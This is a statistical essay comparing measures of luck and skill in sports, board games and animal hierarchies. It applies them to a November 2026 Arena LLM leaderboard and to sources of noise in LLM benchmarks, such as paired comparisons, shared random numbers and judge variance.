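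Gilbert and Wells also obtained records of two card-based hobby games, *Race for the Galaxy* and *Seasons*, from the website Board Game Arena. These players were still learning, and a model that assumes fixed skills would treat their improvement as luck. They therefore kept only matches between people who had played between 150 and 250 games. *Seasons* scored 0.82, and *Race for the Galaxy* scored 0.998, a value at which the better of two randomly chosen players would have about a 51% chance of winning.

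That last figure may be too high. Leaving out both beginners and veterans narrows the range of skill, which raises measured luck in any game. The stated error of 0.00007 is also too small to believe for a data set with about ten matches per player, and suggests that the sampling had not explored the full range of possible values. The paper lists the same numbers of players and matches for *Seasons* as for chess, which is probably a misprint. The gap between *Seasons* and *Race for the Galaxy* is wide enough that their order is plausible. The order also fits their rules, since players of *Race for the Galaxy* choose actions simultaneously and draw cards straight from the deck.

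### Why the same basketball game is 70% or 93% luck

An NBA game scores about 0.93 on the entropy measure and about 0.7 on the performance measure, although both use the same results and estimates of skill. The scores differ because each measure takes a different quantity as its total, and skill's share can be traced from one to the other.

If luck is 0.70 on the performance measure, skill accounts for 30% of the variance in how well a randomly chosen team plays on a given night. A result depends on both teams' performances, but the entropy measure uses only one team's identity, so the opponent's skill and form both count as luck. This halves skill's share to 15%. Recording only who won, without the margin of victory, lowers it to about 10%. Finally, entropy changes little when the chance of winning is near 50%, so converting from variance to bits reduces skill's share to about 7% and leaves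 about 93% for luck.

For example, a team one standard deviation above the average beats a random opponent about 66% of the time, which over a season is enough to separate a contender from a middling side. But the entropy at 66% is 0.92 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even match, so knowing which team is playing removes only 8% of the uncertainty about the result of a single game.

The entropy scale also has a floor well above zero. In a league of 30 teams where the stronger side always won, luck would still be about 0.70, so the NBA's 0.93 is most of the way from there to pure chance, though not 93% of the way. Neither figure is wrong, and both imply that the better of two randomly chosen NBA teams wins about 68% of the time. That agrees with the median of 67% that Lopez and colleagues found from betting odds.

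### A benchmark made from chess

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) developed a measure to help courts decide whether chance predominates in a game. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, they rated each game's players with the Elo system, tuning how fast the ratings change to predict results as well as possible. They took a wider spread of ratings among players with at least 25 matches to mean that skill played a greater role.

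As a reference point for the spread of ratings, researchers replaced a random half of more than four million chess results with coin flips, keeping the usual proportion of draws. Ratings had a standard deviation of 172 points in ordinary chess and 45 in this "50%-chess", so randomizing half the results cut the spread by nearly three quarters. Two-player poker had a standard deviation of 23 points, about the same as chess with three quarters of its results random. A poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent would win only 53% of matches and would need about 105 matches to have a 75% chance of being ahead, compared with three in chess.

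Duersch and colleagues put the spread in Go at 279 points, well above chess. Gilbert and Wells found the same order. The samples are harder to compare, however, because the chess games came from a database that goes back to tournament play and the Go games came from a website open to anyone. Beginners may account for part of the wider spread in Go.

Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024), in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games*, score how much skill a game involves mainly by how much win rates rise with experience. Of their four games, chess ranked highest and the Indian card game Teen Patti lowest. This method would work poorly for an AI leaderboard because a model with fixed weights does not improve with more battles, however good it is.

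### Upsets and levels of skill

All the measures so far put every unexpected result into one category. A narrow favourite that loses and a grandmaster who loses to a beginner both add to luck. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, separate the two cases by adding two numbers to the Bradley–Terry model. If A has score a and B has score b,

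P(A beats B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

The luck parameter, α, is the chance that skill plays no part in the match. The formula can be read as the players tossing a coin with probability α and otherwise playing a game of skill that follows the Bradley–Terry model. A player of unlimited ability wins every game of skill but loses half of the coin tosses, so loses α/2 of all matches. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, α is zero and such a player never loses.

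The depth parameter, β, measures how far apart typical players are in skill. The scores are scaled so that the typical gap between two random players is 1. When α is zero, β is the typical number of skill levels between two players, where one level is a gap that gives the better player a 73% chance of winning. One level is about 174 points on the Arena scale.

Counting levels is an older idea. *Characteristics of Games* proposes lining up players so that each would beat the next at least 60% of the time, and suggests the line might hold 10 to 15 people in chess but only two or three in the dice game Yahtzee. In 1980 the backgammon champion William Robertie counted levels from the worst player to the best, with each level having a 70% to 75% chance of beating the one below. Both counts tend to rise as more people take part, since a larger group contains more extreme players. Jerdee and Newman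 avoid this by using a typical pair of players.

They fitted the model to 15 sets of results from sports, games, and human and animal hierarchies. In the school data, a pupil "wins" when another pupil names them as a friend without being named in return. In the university data, a business school wins when someone it trained is hired by another school. The last column below combines the two fitted averages.

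| Competition | Depth β | Luck α | Chance that the stronger of a typical pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
| International men's soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| High-school friendships | 3.54 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Business school hiring | 4.36 | 0.01 | 98% |
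| Captive mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Captive hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

Every sport and game in the study is shallower than every social hierarchy. Jerdee and Newman suspect that organisers and players prefer even matches because lopsided ones are dull. In the University of Michigan's *‘Shallow’ sports and ‘deep’ social hierarchies*, Newman describes the shallowness as "by design". Depth also depends on which competitors are included. Soccer is deeper than basketball in the study, probably because national teams range from world champions to part-timers, while the NBA contains only elite clubs. Jerdee and Newman also removed all ties, which are more common between equal sides and made up 10% to 30% of the soccer and chess results.

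The hyenas' depth of 100 means little more than "very deep", because once the stronger animal wins nearly every encounter, doubling β changes the prediction only for pairs that are almost equal. The mice are more informative because their hierarchy has clear ranks, yet the weaker mouse wins about one encounter in eight, however large the gap in strength. When Jerdee and Newman fitted the same data with α fixed at zero, the depth fell from 26 to 2.1, close to that of a sport. This happened because a model without a luck parameter fits frequent upsets by narrowing the range of strength.

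### The prediction test

A model with two extra parameters can fit past results better without being more accurate. Jerdee and Newman therefore removed a random 20% of the matches from each data set, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing results, repeating this at least 50 times. They scored each prediction by the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner, which rewards justified confidence and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

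No other model in Jerdee and Newman's comparison beat theirs on any of the 15 data sets by more than the statistical uncertainty. But for sports and games, a version with depth but without the luck parameter α did about as well, so α adds little there. The standard Bradley–Terry fit, which finds the most probable strengths without a prior, did much worse than the same model with a prior. When competitors have few matches, fitting without a prior attributes lucky runs to strength and gives overconfident predictions. The differences between models shrank when Jerdee and Newman counted how often each one predicted the right winner. The comparison left out models that allow cycles, one of which did better on four of the animal data sets in a separate test.

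### Why luck and depth blur together in shallow competitions

A luck value of zero fits the basketball data nearly as well as the fitted value of 0.13, so the data don't show that 13% of NBA games are coin tosses. Jerdee and Newman attribute this to the shape of the curve that turns a gap in score into a chance of winning. Near the middle, the curve is almost a straight line with slope (1 − α)β/4. Raising the luck α flattens it and raising the depth β steepens it, so a competition with more of both can have the same slope as one with less of both.

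The table compares two such competitions. One has no coin tosses and a depth of 1. In the other, a coin toss decides a fifth of all matches and the depth is 1.25.

| Gap in score | Stronger player wins (α = 0, β = 1) | Stronger player wins (α = 0.2, β = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

At the typical gap of 1, an analyst would need about 9,000 matches to tell the two chances apart, even if the players' scores were already known. The difference is obvious only in very uneven matches, but fewer than 5% of random pairs have a gap above 2, and such pairs are even rarer when organisers avoid mismatches. In a deep competition, with a depth of 10, a few dozen matches are enough, because the stronger player in a typical pair wins almost always if α is zero and 90% of the time if α is 0.2.

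Even in shallow competitions, the data determine how predictable the matches are overall. Jerdee and Newman calculated the average entropy of a result for someone who knows both players, and found that the combinations of luck and depth that fit a data set equally well nearly all give the same entropy. An analyst can therefore report a sport's total unpredictability with some confidence but have little idea how much of it comes from luck and how much from closely matched players.

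This entropy is lower than the one in Gilbert and Wells's measure, which uses only one player's name. In the four-player example, the uncertainty in a result is 0.75 bits if we know one player's name and 0.60 bits if we know both. The 0.15-bit difference is luck in which opponent the player draws.

### What counts as luck under each measure

| Measure | What counts as luck | What it describes | Figure for the NBA |
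|---|---|---|---|
| Luck share (Tango, Mauboussin) | The variance in win rates that equal teams would produce | A season | 13% |
| R* (Getty and colleagues) | Differences between a competitor's two half-season win rates | A season | Towards the skill end |
| Entropy measure (Gilbert and Wells) | Uncertainty that remains after learning one competitor's name, including who the opponent is | One match against a random opponent | 92–95% |
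| Performance measure (Gilbert and Wells) | Variation in how well the same competitor plays from match to match | One performance | 68–78% |
| Spread of ratings (Duersch and colleagues) | Whatever keeps ratings close together, compared with chess results mixed with coin flips | A population of players | Not tested |
| Luck parameter α (Jerdee and Newman) | Only results that ignore skill completely, so that even an unbeatable player can lose | One match | 13%, but possibly zero |

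## Applying the measures to an arena leaderboard

Arena publishes scores and margins of error but no luck shares. The luck shares and win rates given for it here are original calculations. The example throughout is the 18 November 2026 version of the text leaderboard without ties. The table has 421 entries, with scores from 1,550 down to 702, and gives each entry's provider, margin of error, number of votes and price, but not the model's name. The rank spreads have lost their dashes, so "311" beside the fourth entry means 3 to 11. The margins of error confirm this reading, because only two entries have intervals entirely above the fourth entry's, so its best possible rank is third. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, so anyone can repeat the calculations for other dates.

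### From margins of error to a luck share

For a league table, the luck variance has to come from an assumption about coin tosses. Arena's margins make this step unnecessary, because the luck variance of a score is the square of its standard error. The leader's margin is ±13, so its standard error is 13/1.96, or 6.6 points, and the square of that is 44. An entry with a margin of ±4 has a squared standard error of only 4.2. The average over the first 20 entries is 13.0, and the variance of their scores is 202, so

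luck share = 13.0 / 202 = 6.4%

If the 20 entries were equally good, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Their actual standard deviation is 14.2, and removing the variation due to chance would reduce it only to 13.7.

Much of that spread comes from the top three entries, which have 1,550, 1,547 and 1,533 points. The other 17 have between 1,501 and 1,526. Without the top three, the luck share rises to 16%. Changing the lower cut-off matters much less, since the variance stays close to 200 whether the group has 19 entries or 23.

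| Group | Average squared standard error | Variance of scores | Luck share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 421 entries | 28.8 | 33,124 | 0.09% |
| First 100 | 11.1 | 671 | 1.6% |
| First 50 | 12.5 | 296 | 4.2% |
| First 20 | 13.0 | 202 | 6.4% |
| First 10 | 13.4 | 159 | 8.4% |
| Ranks 4 to 20 | 10.9 | 68 | 16% |

The average error is larger on the whole board than among the leaders, yet the luck share is about 70 times smaller because the scores on the whole board span a wider range. The board still lists models from 2023, and according to Arena, the average score of the five leading models has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. The luck share of 0.09% therefore mostly reflects how much models have improved in three and a half years, and is little help in choosing between two current models.

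An average also hides differences between entries. With a skill variance of 189, the leader's luck share is 44/(44 + 189), or 19%, because it has only 3,309 votes. The sixth entry has 64,350 votes and a luck share of 2%.

### Whether the margins are wide enough

These figures assume the published margins are correct. The coin-toss formula allows a rough check because it sets a minimum for the margin. The win rate of an entry with n votes has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, and comes closest to that when the opponents are as good as the entry. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate is worth about seven Arena points. Even with perfectly matched opponents of known strength, the margin would therefore be about 681/√n points, and uneven opponents make it wider.

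| Rank | Votes | Minimum margin | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,309 | ±11.8 | ±13 |
| 6 | 64,350 | ±2.7 | ±4 |
| 264 | 595 | ±27.9 | ±33 |
| 267 | 133,332 | ±1.9 | ±5 |

The margins pass this test. For entries with few votes, they are only slightly above the minimum, so nearly all of the stated error comes from chance in the votes. For an old entry with 133,332 votes, the published margin is more than twice the minimum, likely because Arena reweights battles and the opponents' strength is uncertain.

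The luck share also assumes that the errors in different scores are independent. They can't be entirely independent, because the Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the scores together from shared opponents. If part of the error moves all 20 leading scores up or down together, it widens every margin of error without changing the gaps between entries, and the 6.4% is too high.

Repeat voters could push the figure the other way. According to Arena's FAQ, visitors may vote as often as they like, and ten votes from one person are weaker evidence than ten votes from ten people. The site draws new models after every vote, however, so one visitor's votes are spread over many entries. A visitor with a strong taste for, say, long answers would still favour the same kind of model each time. The luck share depends on the square of the margins, so it is sensitive to any such error in them. If the true standard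 errors were twice the published ones, the luck share would be 26% for the first 20 entries and still under 0.4% for the whole board.

### Why a band of neighbouring ranks gives the wrong answer

Luck seems to matter most in the middle of the table. The 23 entries from rank 29 to rank 51 have scores between 1,478 and 1,492. Their average squared standard error is 11.4 and the variance of their scores is 11.9, which gives a luck share of 96%. This high share does not establish that the entries are almost equally good or that chance produced their order.

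That conclusion doesn't follow, because the method of choosing the band produces most of the result. Choosing entries by their published scores limits the spread of those scores to 14 points, however different the models are. The luck term has no such limit. A narrower band makes the problem obvious:

| Band | Average squared standard error | Variance of scores | Apparent luck share |
|---|---|---|---|
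| Ranks 29 to 51 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 96% |
| Ranks 32 to 47 | 8.9 | 2.5 | About 350% |
| The seven entries with exactly 1,484 points | 9.2 | 0 | Undefined |

The variances of skill and luck add only if the two are independent, and selecting models by score makes them dependent. A model with a true score of 1,500 gets into the band only if chance lowered its published score, and one with a true score of 1,470 gets in only if chance raised it. Within the band, the better models therefore tend to have been unlucky and the weaker ones lucky. This partly cancels the differences in skill, so the published scores are closer together than the true ones.

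A rough correction is to add the error variance to the variance of the published scores instead of subtracting it. If true scores are spread fairly evenly over this part of the board, the gap between each model's true and published scores is unrelated to its published score. The variance of the true scores is then about 11.9 + 11.4, or 23.3, which is a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The usual subtraction gives a skill variance of only 0.5, which is a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The order within the band is still very uncertain, but the models in it differ in skill.

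The top 20 entries are also chosen by score, but the distortion is much smaller because the group has a cut-off only at the lower end and its scores span 49 points, many times the typical error.

### Groups fixed before the vote

A fairer figure comes from a group whose membership doesn't depend on the votes, such as models with the same provider or price, both of which the table lists. Ten of Anthropic's 34 entries cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have this price on the default board, so the ten are probably successive Opus models at different reasoning settings. Meta's five proprietary entries are another such group.

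| Group | Average squared standard error | Variance of scores | Luck share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 Anthropic entries | 7.7 | 9,229 | 0.08% |
| Ten Anthropic entries at $5 and $25 | 6.1 | 233 | 2.6% |
| Five proprietary Meta entries | 13.8 | 147 | 9.4% |

The ten entries with the same price score between 1,479 and 1,522 points. Their scores overlap with most of the band from rank 29 to rank 51, and three of them are in it. As a group fixed in advance, they have a luck share of 2.6% instead of 96%.

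Like a 30-team league, these groups are small, so their luck shares are uncertain. If the entries are a sample from a bell curve, the 95% interval is about 0.8% to 5.5% for the ten Anthropic entries and 1% to 26% for the five Meta entries. A provider's entries aren't independent draws, though, because a company usually releases a model when it expects an improvement on the last one. Meta's share is higher because its models have fewer votes on average and four of the five lie within 12 points of one another.

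### How much luck is in one vote

A score can be 94% skill even if each vote behind it is almost pure luck. For a single vote, Gilbert and Wells's entropy measure uses each entry's win rate against a random opponent from the same group, which can be calculated from the Arena scores.

When win rates are close to one half, a shortcut replaces the logarithms. The entropy of a result falls below one bit by about (2/ln 2) times the squared distance of the win rate from one half. Averaging over all the entries gives the information that a name provides:

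I ≈ (2 / ln 2) × variance of win rates

The factor 2/ln 2 is about 2.885. At a win rate of 60%, the shortcut gives an entropy of 0.971 bits, which is correct to three decimal places. At 90%, it gives 0.54 bits, but the true value is 0.47.

Among the top 20 entries, the leader would win 55.1% of battles against a randomly chosen opponent from the other 19, and the entry in 20th place would win 47.7%. The variance of the win rates is about 0.00044, so knowing an entry's name provides about 0.0013 bits of information about whether it wins a battle. Luck therefore accounts for 99.9% of the uncertainty in a single vote.

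On the whole board, the leader would win about 78% of battles against a random entry, and the last entry would win about 6%. The variance of the win rates is about 0.034, so the shortcut gives a luck share of 90%. The exact entropies give 89.5%, which is more accurate because many of the win rates are far from one half. The luck share can't fall below about 72% in a large population, so knowing one entry's name provides a little over a third of the information it ever could.

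Gilbert and Wells's performance measure also requires the variance of the noise in each performance. In the Bradley–Terry model, this noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve with a variance of π²/6, or 1.645. On the same scale, scores across the whole leaderboard have a variance of 1.10, so luck's share of the total variance is 1.645/(1.645 + 1.10), or 0.60. For the first 20 entries, luck's share is 0.996.

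| Measure | All 421 entries | First 20 entries | Comparable figures from sports and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, entropy measure | 0.895 | 0.999 | NFL 0.90–0.93, baseball 0.99 |
| Luck, performance measure | 0.60 | 0.996 | Go 0.59, *Race for the Galaxy* 0.998 |
| Chance that the better of a random pair wins | 72% | 52% | NBA 67%, baseball 56% |

A vote between two random entries on the board is about as predictable as an NFL game. A vote between two of the top 20 is less predictable than a baseball game and close to a game of *Race for the Galaxy*. The low predictability among the top 20 reflects how similar those models are, as the paradox of skill would suggest, and doesn't mean that visitors vote carelessly.

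### The opponents a visitor really sees

The 89.5% figure assumes that every pair of entries is equally likely to meet, so it describes a battle that few visitors will see. Many of Arena's 421 entries no longer appear in battles, because the site retires models when, for example, a newer version exists. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the sampling policy as of April 2026, says that the site may also draw new and leading models more often. The current policy still describes the chances of being drawn as typically uniform, with adjustments, but no longer gives the example of new and leading models.

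Real battles are therefore more evenly matched than random ones. If all opponents came from the first 100 entries, luck would make up 99.6% of a vote, and the figure for an ordinary battle in November 2026 was probably closer to that than to 89.5%. The scores are less affected because Arena reweights the battles.

### What leaving out ties changes

Leaving out ties widens the gaps between scores. The first and fifteenth entries were 35 points apart on Arena's default board of the same date, which includes ties, and 45 points apart without ties. This is expected if a tie counts as half a win for each side, because ties then pull every win rate towards 50%. A difference of this size would follow if a little under a quarter of battles ended in ties.

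The luck share of a score should be nearly the same on both boards, because removing ties stretches the real gaps and the errors by the same factor when entries are closely matched. Counting ties does raise the measured luck in a single battle, because Gilbert and Wells's entropy measure treats a tie as a third outcome, and knowing an entry's name does little to predict a tie. If every entry tied in 23% of its battles, luck on the whole board would rise from 89.5% to about 95%. That assumption is crude, because ties are probably more common between similar models.

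Ties have also become a smaller part of the data. Since May 2026, the scores have included votes from battles that Arena inserts into ordinary chats. According to its changelog, Arena discards these battles if the visitor skips the vote, so each one that counts has a winner.

### From one vote to thousands

A single vote is 99.9% luck, but a score is 6.4% luck because it combines many votes. The formula we used for league tables also gives K here, the number of votes at which luck and skill contribute equally.

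For the first 20 entries, K is about 640 votes, compared with 13 games for a league like the NBA and 74 for baseball. By this formula, an entry with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the board, would have a luck share of 39%. For the leader, with 3,309 votes, the formula gives 16%, close to the 19% calculated from the leader's published margin. The formula should give the lower figure, because it counts only the luck of the votes and assumes evenly matched opponents.

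Across the whole board, K is only about seven votes. A handful of battles against random opponents would be enough to distinguish a 2023 model from a current one, but it takes hundreds to learn as much about the differences among the leaders. If a new model ranks near the top, most of its votes go towards measuring gaps of a few points.

### Depth of competition

Depth is the number of skill levels between two typical competitors. Jerdee and Newman's full model estimates it from a record of individual battles, which the table doesn't contain. They also suggest a quicker estimate from the spread of the fitted scores, which in their data agreed well with the depth they found when they left out the luck parameter.

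Scores across the whole board have a standard deviation of 182 points. The typical gap between two random entries is √2 times that, or 257 points. Dividing by the 174 points in one level gives a depth of about 1.48. In Jerdee and Newman's fits without a luck parameter, men's tennis had a depth of 1.34 and tournaments of the video game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* had a depth of 1.55. Neither their data nor this version of the board includes ties, which makes the figures easier to compare. The comparison is still approximate, because their method assumes that skill follows a bell curve, and the Arena scores have a long tail of weak old models.

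The board spans 4.9 levels from the best entry to the worst, compared with 5.0 for international soccer and 5.9 for tennis. *Characteristics of Games* proposes counting the longest chain of players in which each would beat the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, and the longest such chain on the board has 12 entries, which is within the range the book suggests for chess.

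The depth among the first 20 entries is 0.11, compared with 0.60 for tournament Scrabble, the shallowest competition in Jerdee and Newman's study. The leader would beat the twentieth entry only 57% of the time, so no two of the 20 are far enough apart to form even a two-member line.

### Votes cast at random

On a voting site, Jerdee and Newman's luck parameter, α, would be the share of votes that have nothing to do with the answers, such as those of visitors who click without reading. Votes from a visitor who always picks the left-hand answer would also count, provided the site assigns the sides at random.

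In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considered those votes arbitrary. This kind of filter needs enough votes from one person to detect a pattern, so it is unlikely to catch someone who casts two arbitrary votes and leaves.

Readers can't tell from the scores how many random votes remain. Arena's Bradley–Terry fit has no luck parameter, so random votes move the scores closer together. If 10% of votes were random, the gaps between leading models would be about 11% wider among visitors who read the answers than on the leaderboard, but the same leaderboard could also result from no random votes and narrower gaps.

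Even a full record of battles among the leaders would hardly help in estimating the share of random votes. Suppose one analyst assumes no random votes, and another assumes 10% random votes and gaps between entries that are 11% wider. Their predictions for a battle between the first and twentieth entries differ by about 0.01 percentage points. Telling the two predictions apart would take roughly 80 million battles between those entries, more than eight times the number of votes Arena had collected for the whole text leaderboard.

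Battles between unevenly matched models are far more informative. At a gap of 257 points, the two predictions are 81.5% and 80.5%, and about 5,500 battles would be enough to tell them apart if the scores were already known. A researcher with the individual votes could look for α in battles between strong and weak models. But a low win rate for the strong model would not be conclusive, because visitors who read both answers to an easy question may have no good reason to prefer either.

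## Where the chance in a comparison comes from, and how to reduce it

Chance enters a battle through the prompt, the generated answers, the voter, the side of the screen each answer appears on and the choice of opponent. There are three ways to reduce it. Repetition averages it out over more battles. Pairing compares two models under the same conditions, so that anything that helps or hurts both cancels out. Modelling estimates the size of an effect, such as an advantage for the left-hand answer, and removes it from the scores.

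| Source of chance | Repetition | Pairing | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Helps, if the prompts are new | Removes difficulty that both models share | Helps if the site records the type of prompt |
| Generated answer | Helps | Helps only if the models share random numbers | Little use |
| Voter or judge | Helps, if the judges differ | Removes leniency towards both answers | Removes known biases |
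| Side of the screen | Helps, if sides are random | Removes it, if a judge sees both orders | Removes the average effect |
| Opponent | Helps | Removes it, if all models face the same opponents | The Bradley–Terry fit adjusts for strength |

### Prediction noise and data noise

Chance is easier to take apart in a scored test, where each answer is right or wrong and a researcher can ask the same question many times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two kinds. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because a test contains one set of questions and not another, equally good set. If A is a model's score on a random question x, and ε stands for the random draws that produce the answer, the law of total variance gives

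Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance is how much the model's average score varies from question to question. The prediction variance is how much its score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, averaged over all the questions.

Suppose one model always solves the same half of the questions and always fails the other half, while another has a 50% chance on every question. Both have a variance of 0.25 per question, but it is all data variance for the first model and all prediction variance for the second. Asking each question 100 times would therefore make our estimate of the second model's score much more precise, but wouldn't improve our estimate of the first's.

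Pairing reduces data noise. When models A and B answer the same questions,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to do worse on the same questions, and Wang found that this is true of models with similar overall accuracy. The figures for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, show how much this matters. They are for two models that each solve about half the problems, and "averaging" means averaging many answers to each problem.

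| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 12% |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Getting from 12% to 2–4% by adding problems alone would take between 9 and 36 times as many.

Pairing and averaging help equally here, and Wang's theoretical model of test questions explains why. In this model, both AI models have the same chance of solving a given question, and most questions are either very easy or very hard. (The chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the overall accuracy.) Half of each AI model's variance is then data variance and half is prediction variance. Pairing cancels the data half and averaging removes the prediction half, so either method halves the variance. Using both would leave no error if the theory were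 exact, but 1–2% remains because real models don't have exactly the same chance of solving each question.

### Every pair of models at once

Paired analysis compares two models, but a leaderboard lists dozens. Wang therefore used millions of results on individual questions to calculate the paired error for every pair of models on each test, and focused on pairs with similar accuracy.

The total noise in a comparison is predictable. For nearly any pair of models with accuracy near p on a test of N questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(p(1 − p)/N), so a reader can judge a published result without seeing the individual answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models that each solve about half the tasks need to differ by about 4.4 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

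The other finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the models are paired. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, and the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. The ratio was about six to one on SWE-bench Verified for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. In that case, averaging 36 attempts at each task would reduce the total error to about a quarter of its single-attempt size. Even averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

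The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most probable tokens. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, with about the same total. Other exceptions include multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing, where the total noise is higher than the theory predicts. *Brittlebench* (2026) also estimates the noise from question wording, but its estimate is an upper limit because it can include run-to-run noise.

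Averaging can also make a difference look more important than it is. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. With enough answers, the one-point difference becomes statistically certain. But if each model answered every question many times and used its majority answer, both would score 100%.

### What carries over to votes

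All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the finding about prediction noise may not hold for votes. The benefit of pairing does carry over, because in an Arena battle both models answer the same prompt and the same visitor judges both answers. A difficult prompt or a harsh visitor therefore doesn't favour either side. The remaining chance comes from prompts that suit one model better than the other, from the particular answers generated, and from the visitor's taste.

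We can't tell from the votes how much each of these contributes, because visitors write their own prompts and the site rarely has several votes on the same prompt. Separating luck in the choice of prompt from luck in the models' answers would require giving the same two models the same prompt repeatedly, with fresh answers each time.

That would be a poor way to improve the scores, however. If V votes are spread over n prompts, the variance of a win rate is

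variance = (variance between prompts) / n + (variance within a prompt) / V

For a fixed number of votes, chance affects a comparison least when every vote has its own prompt. Repeating questions helps on HumanEval because it has only 164 of them. An arena gets new prompts without extra work, so an extra vote reduces chance more on a new prompt than on an old one.

Wang also criticises the original Chatbot Arena paper, by Chiang and colleagues, for basing each model's error bar on a comparison with a fixed reference. Two versions of the same model may be very similar to each other but very different from the reference. The error in the difference between them would then be much smaller than their separate error bars suggest. In general, a single error bar per model can't be right for every comparison, although Wang found few cases like this in the scored tests.

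### Giving two models the same random numbers

A language model can draw its next token by generating a random number for each possible token, adding it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picking the token with the highest total. Each model normally uses its own random numbers, but in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had models share them. Two identical models then give identical answers, so neither can beat the other by luck, and similar models give the same answer more often than they otherwise would.

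On scored tests, sharing random draws reduces the variance of the difference between two models' scores if the models tend to be right on the same draws. The expected difference stays the same, because each model still gives each answer with the same probability. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions, sharing let them estimate the difference just as accurately with 40% fewer answers. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and was close to zero for very different ones.

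In head-to-head comparisons, sharing randomness between the models changes the win rates themselves. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one. Model A gives the good answer 60% of the time and model B gives it 50% of the time, and they tie when they give the same answer.

| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random numbers | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Shared random numbers | 10% | 0% | 90% |

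A's wins exceed B's by 10 percentage points with either separate or shared random numbers. If a tie counts as half a win, A scores 55% in both cases. If the leaderboard discards ties, A wins 60% of the remaining battles with separate random numbers and 100% with shared ones. A Bradley–Terry fit to the 100% result would put A infinitely far ahead.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the effect of sharing random numbers between models on six Llama models, three of which were compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each model answered each of 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users ten times, and GPT-4o judged the answers. For one compressed version, sharing random numbers increased the number of ties by 24% against the uncompressed original and by 11% and 15% against the other two compressed versions. With separate random numbers, the original's average win rate was 38.6% and this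 compressed version's was 38.3%, too close to tell which was better. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original was clearly first.

The paper also constructs an example with three models, one of which comes last with separate random numbers and first with shared ones, even with unlimited data. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may come from randomness in how models generate answers. But the reversal in their example depends on counting a tie as no win. If a tie counts as half a win, the same model comes first under both methods.

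Arena could not easily adopt the technique because it requires models with the same token vocabulary and access to their token probabilities, which companies may not share. The technique is better suited to a developer comparing versions of one model.

### Who judges

People often disagree about which answer is better. For *DashArena*, a benchmark of AI-built data dashboards, Wang and Deng (2026) asked people with experience in dashboard design to judge 100 pairs, with three people per pair. All three agreed on only 52 pairs, which implies that two people judging the same pair would agree about 68% of the time. If Arena's visitors disagreed as often, giving a battle to a different visitor would change the result about one time in three.

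Adding more voters averages out individual tastes. One AI judge, however, can give thousands of verdicts that all share the same bias, and running it again on the same answer does little about this. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores differed two to four times as much between three AI judges as between reruns of one judge. New answers from the tested model are also more useful than new verdicts from the same judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that generating a new answer produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the same answer again.

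Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out how each source of variance shrinks. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, and judged all the answers, including their own. For GPT-5.2, the variance per score was 0.634 between questions, 0.076 between answers to the same question, 0.339 between judges and 0.564 from everything else. With one answer per question and one judge, the benchmark score averages over 80 questions but still uses only one judge:

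variance of the score = (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564) / 80 + 0.339 = 0.355

The choice of judge accounts for about 96% of this. Eight hundred questions would reduce the total only to 0.341.

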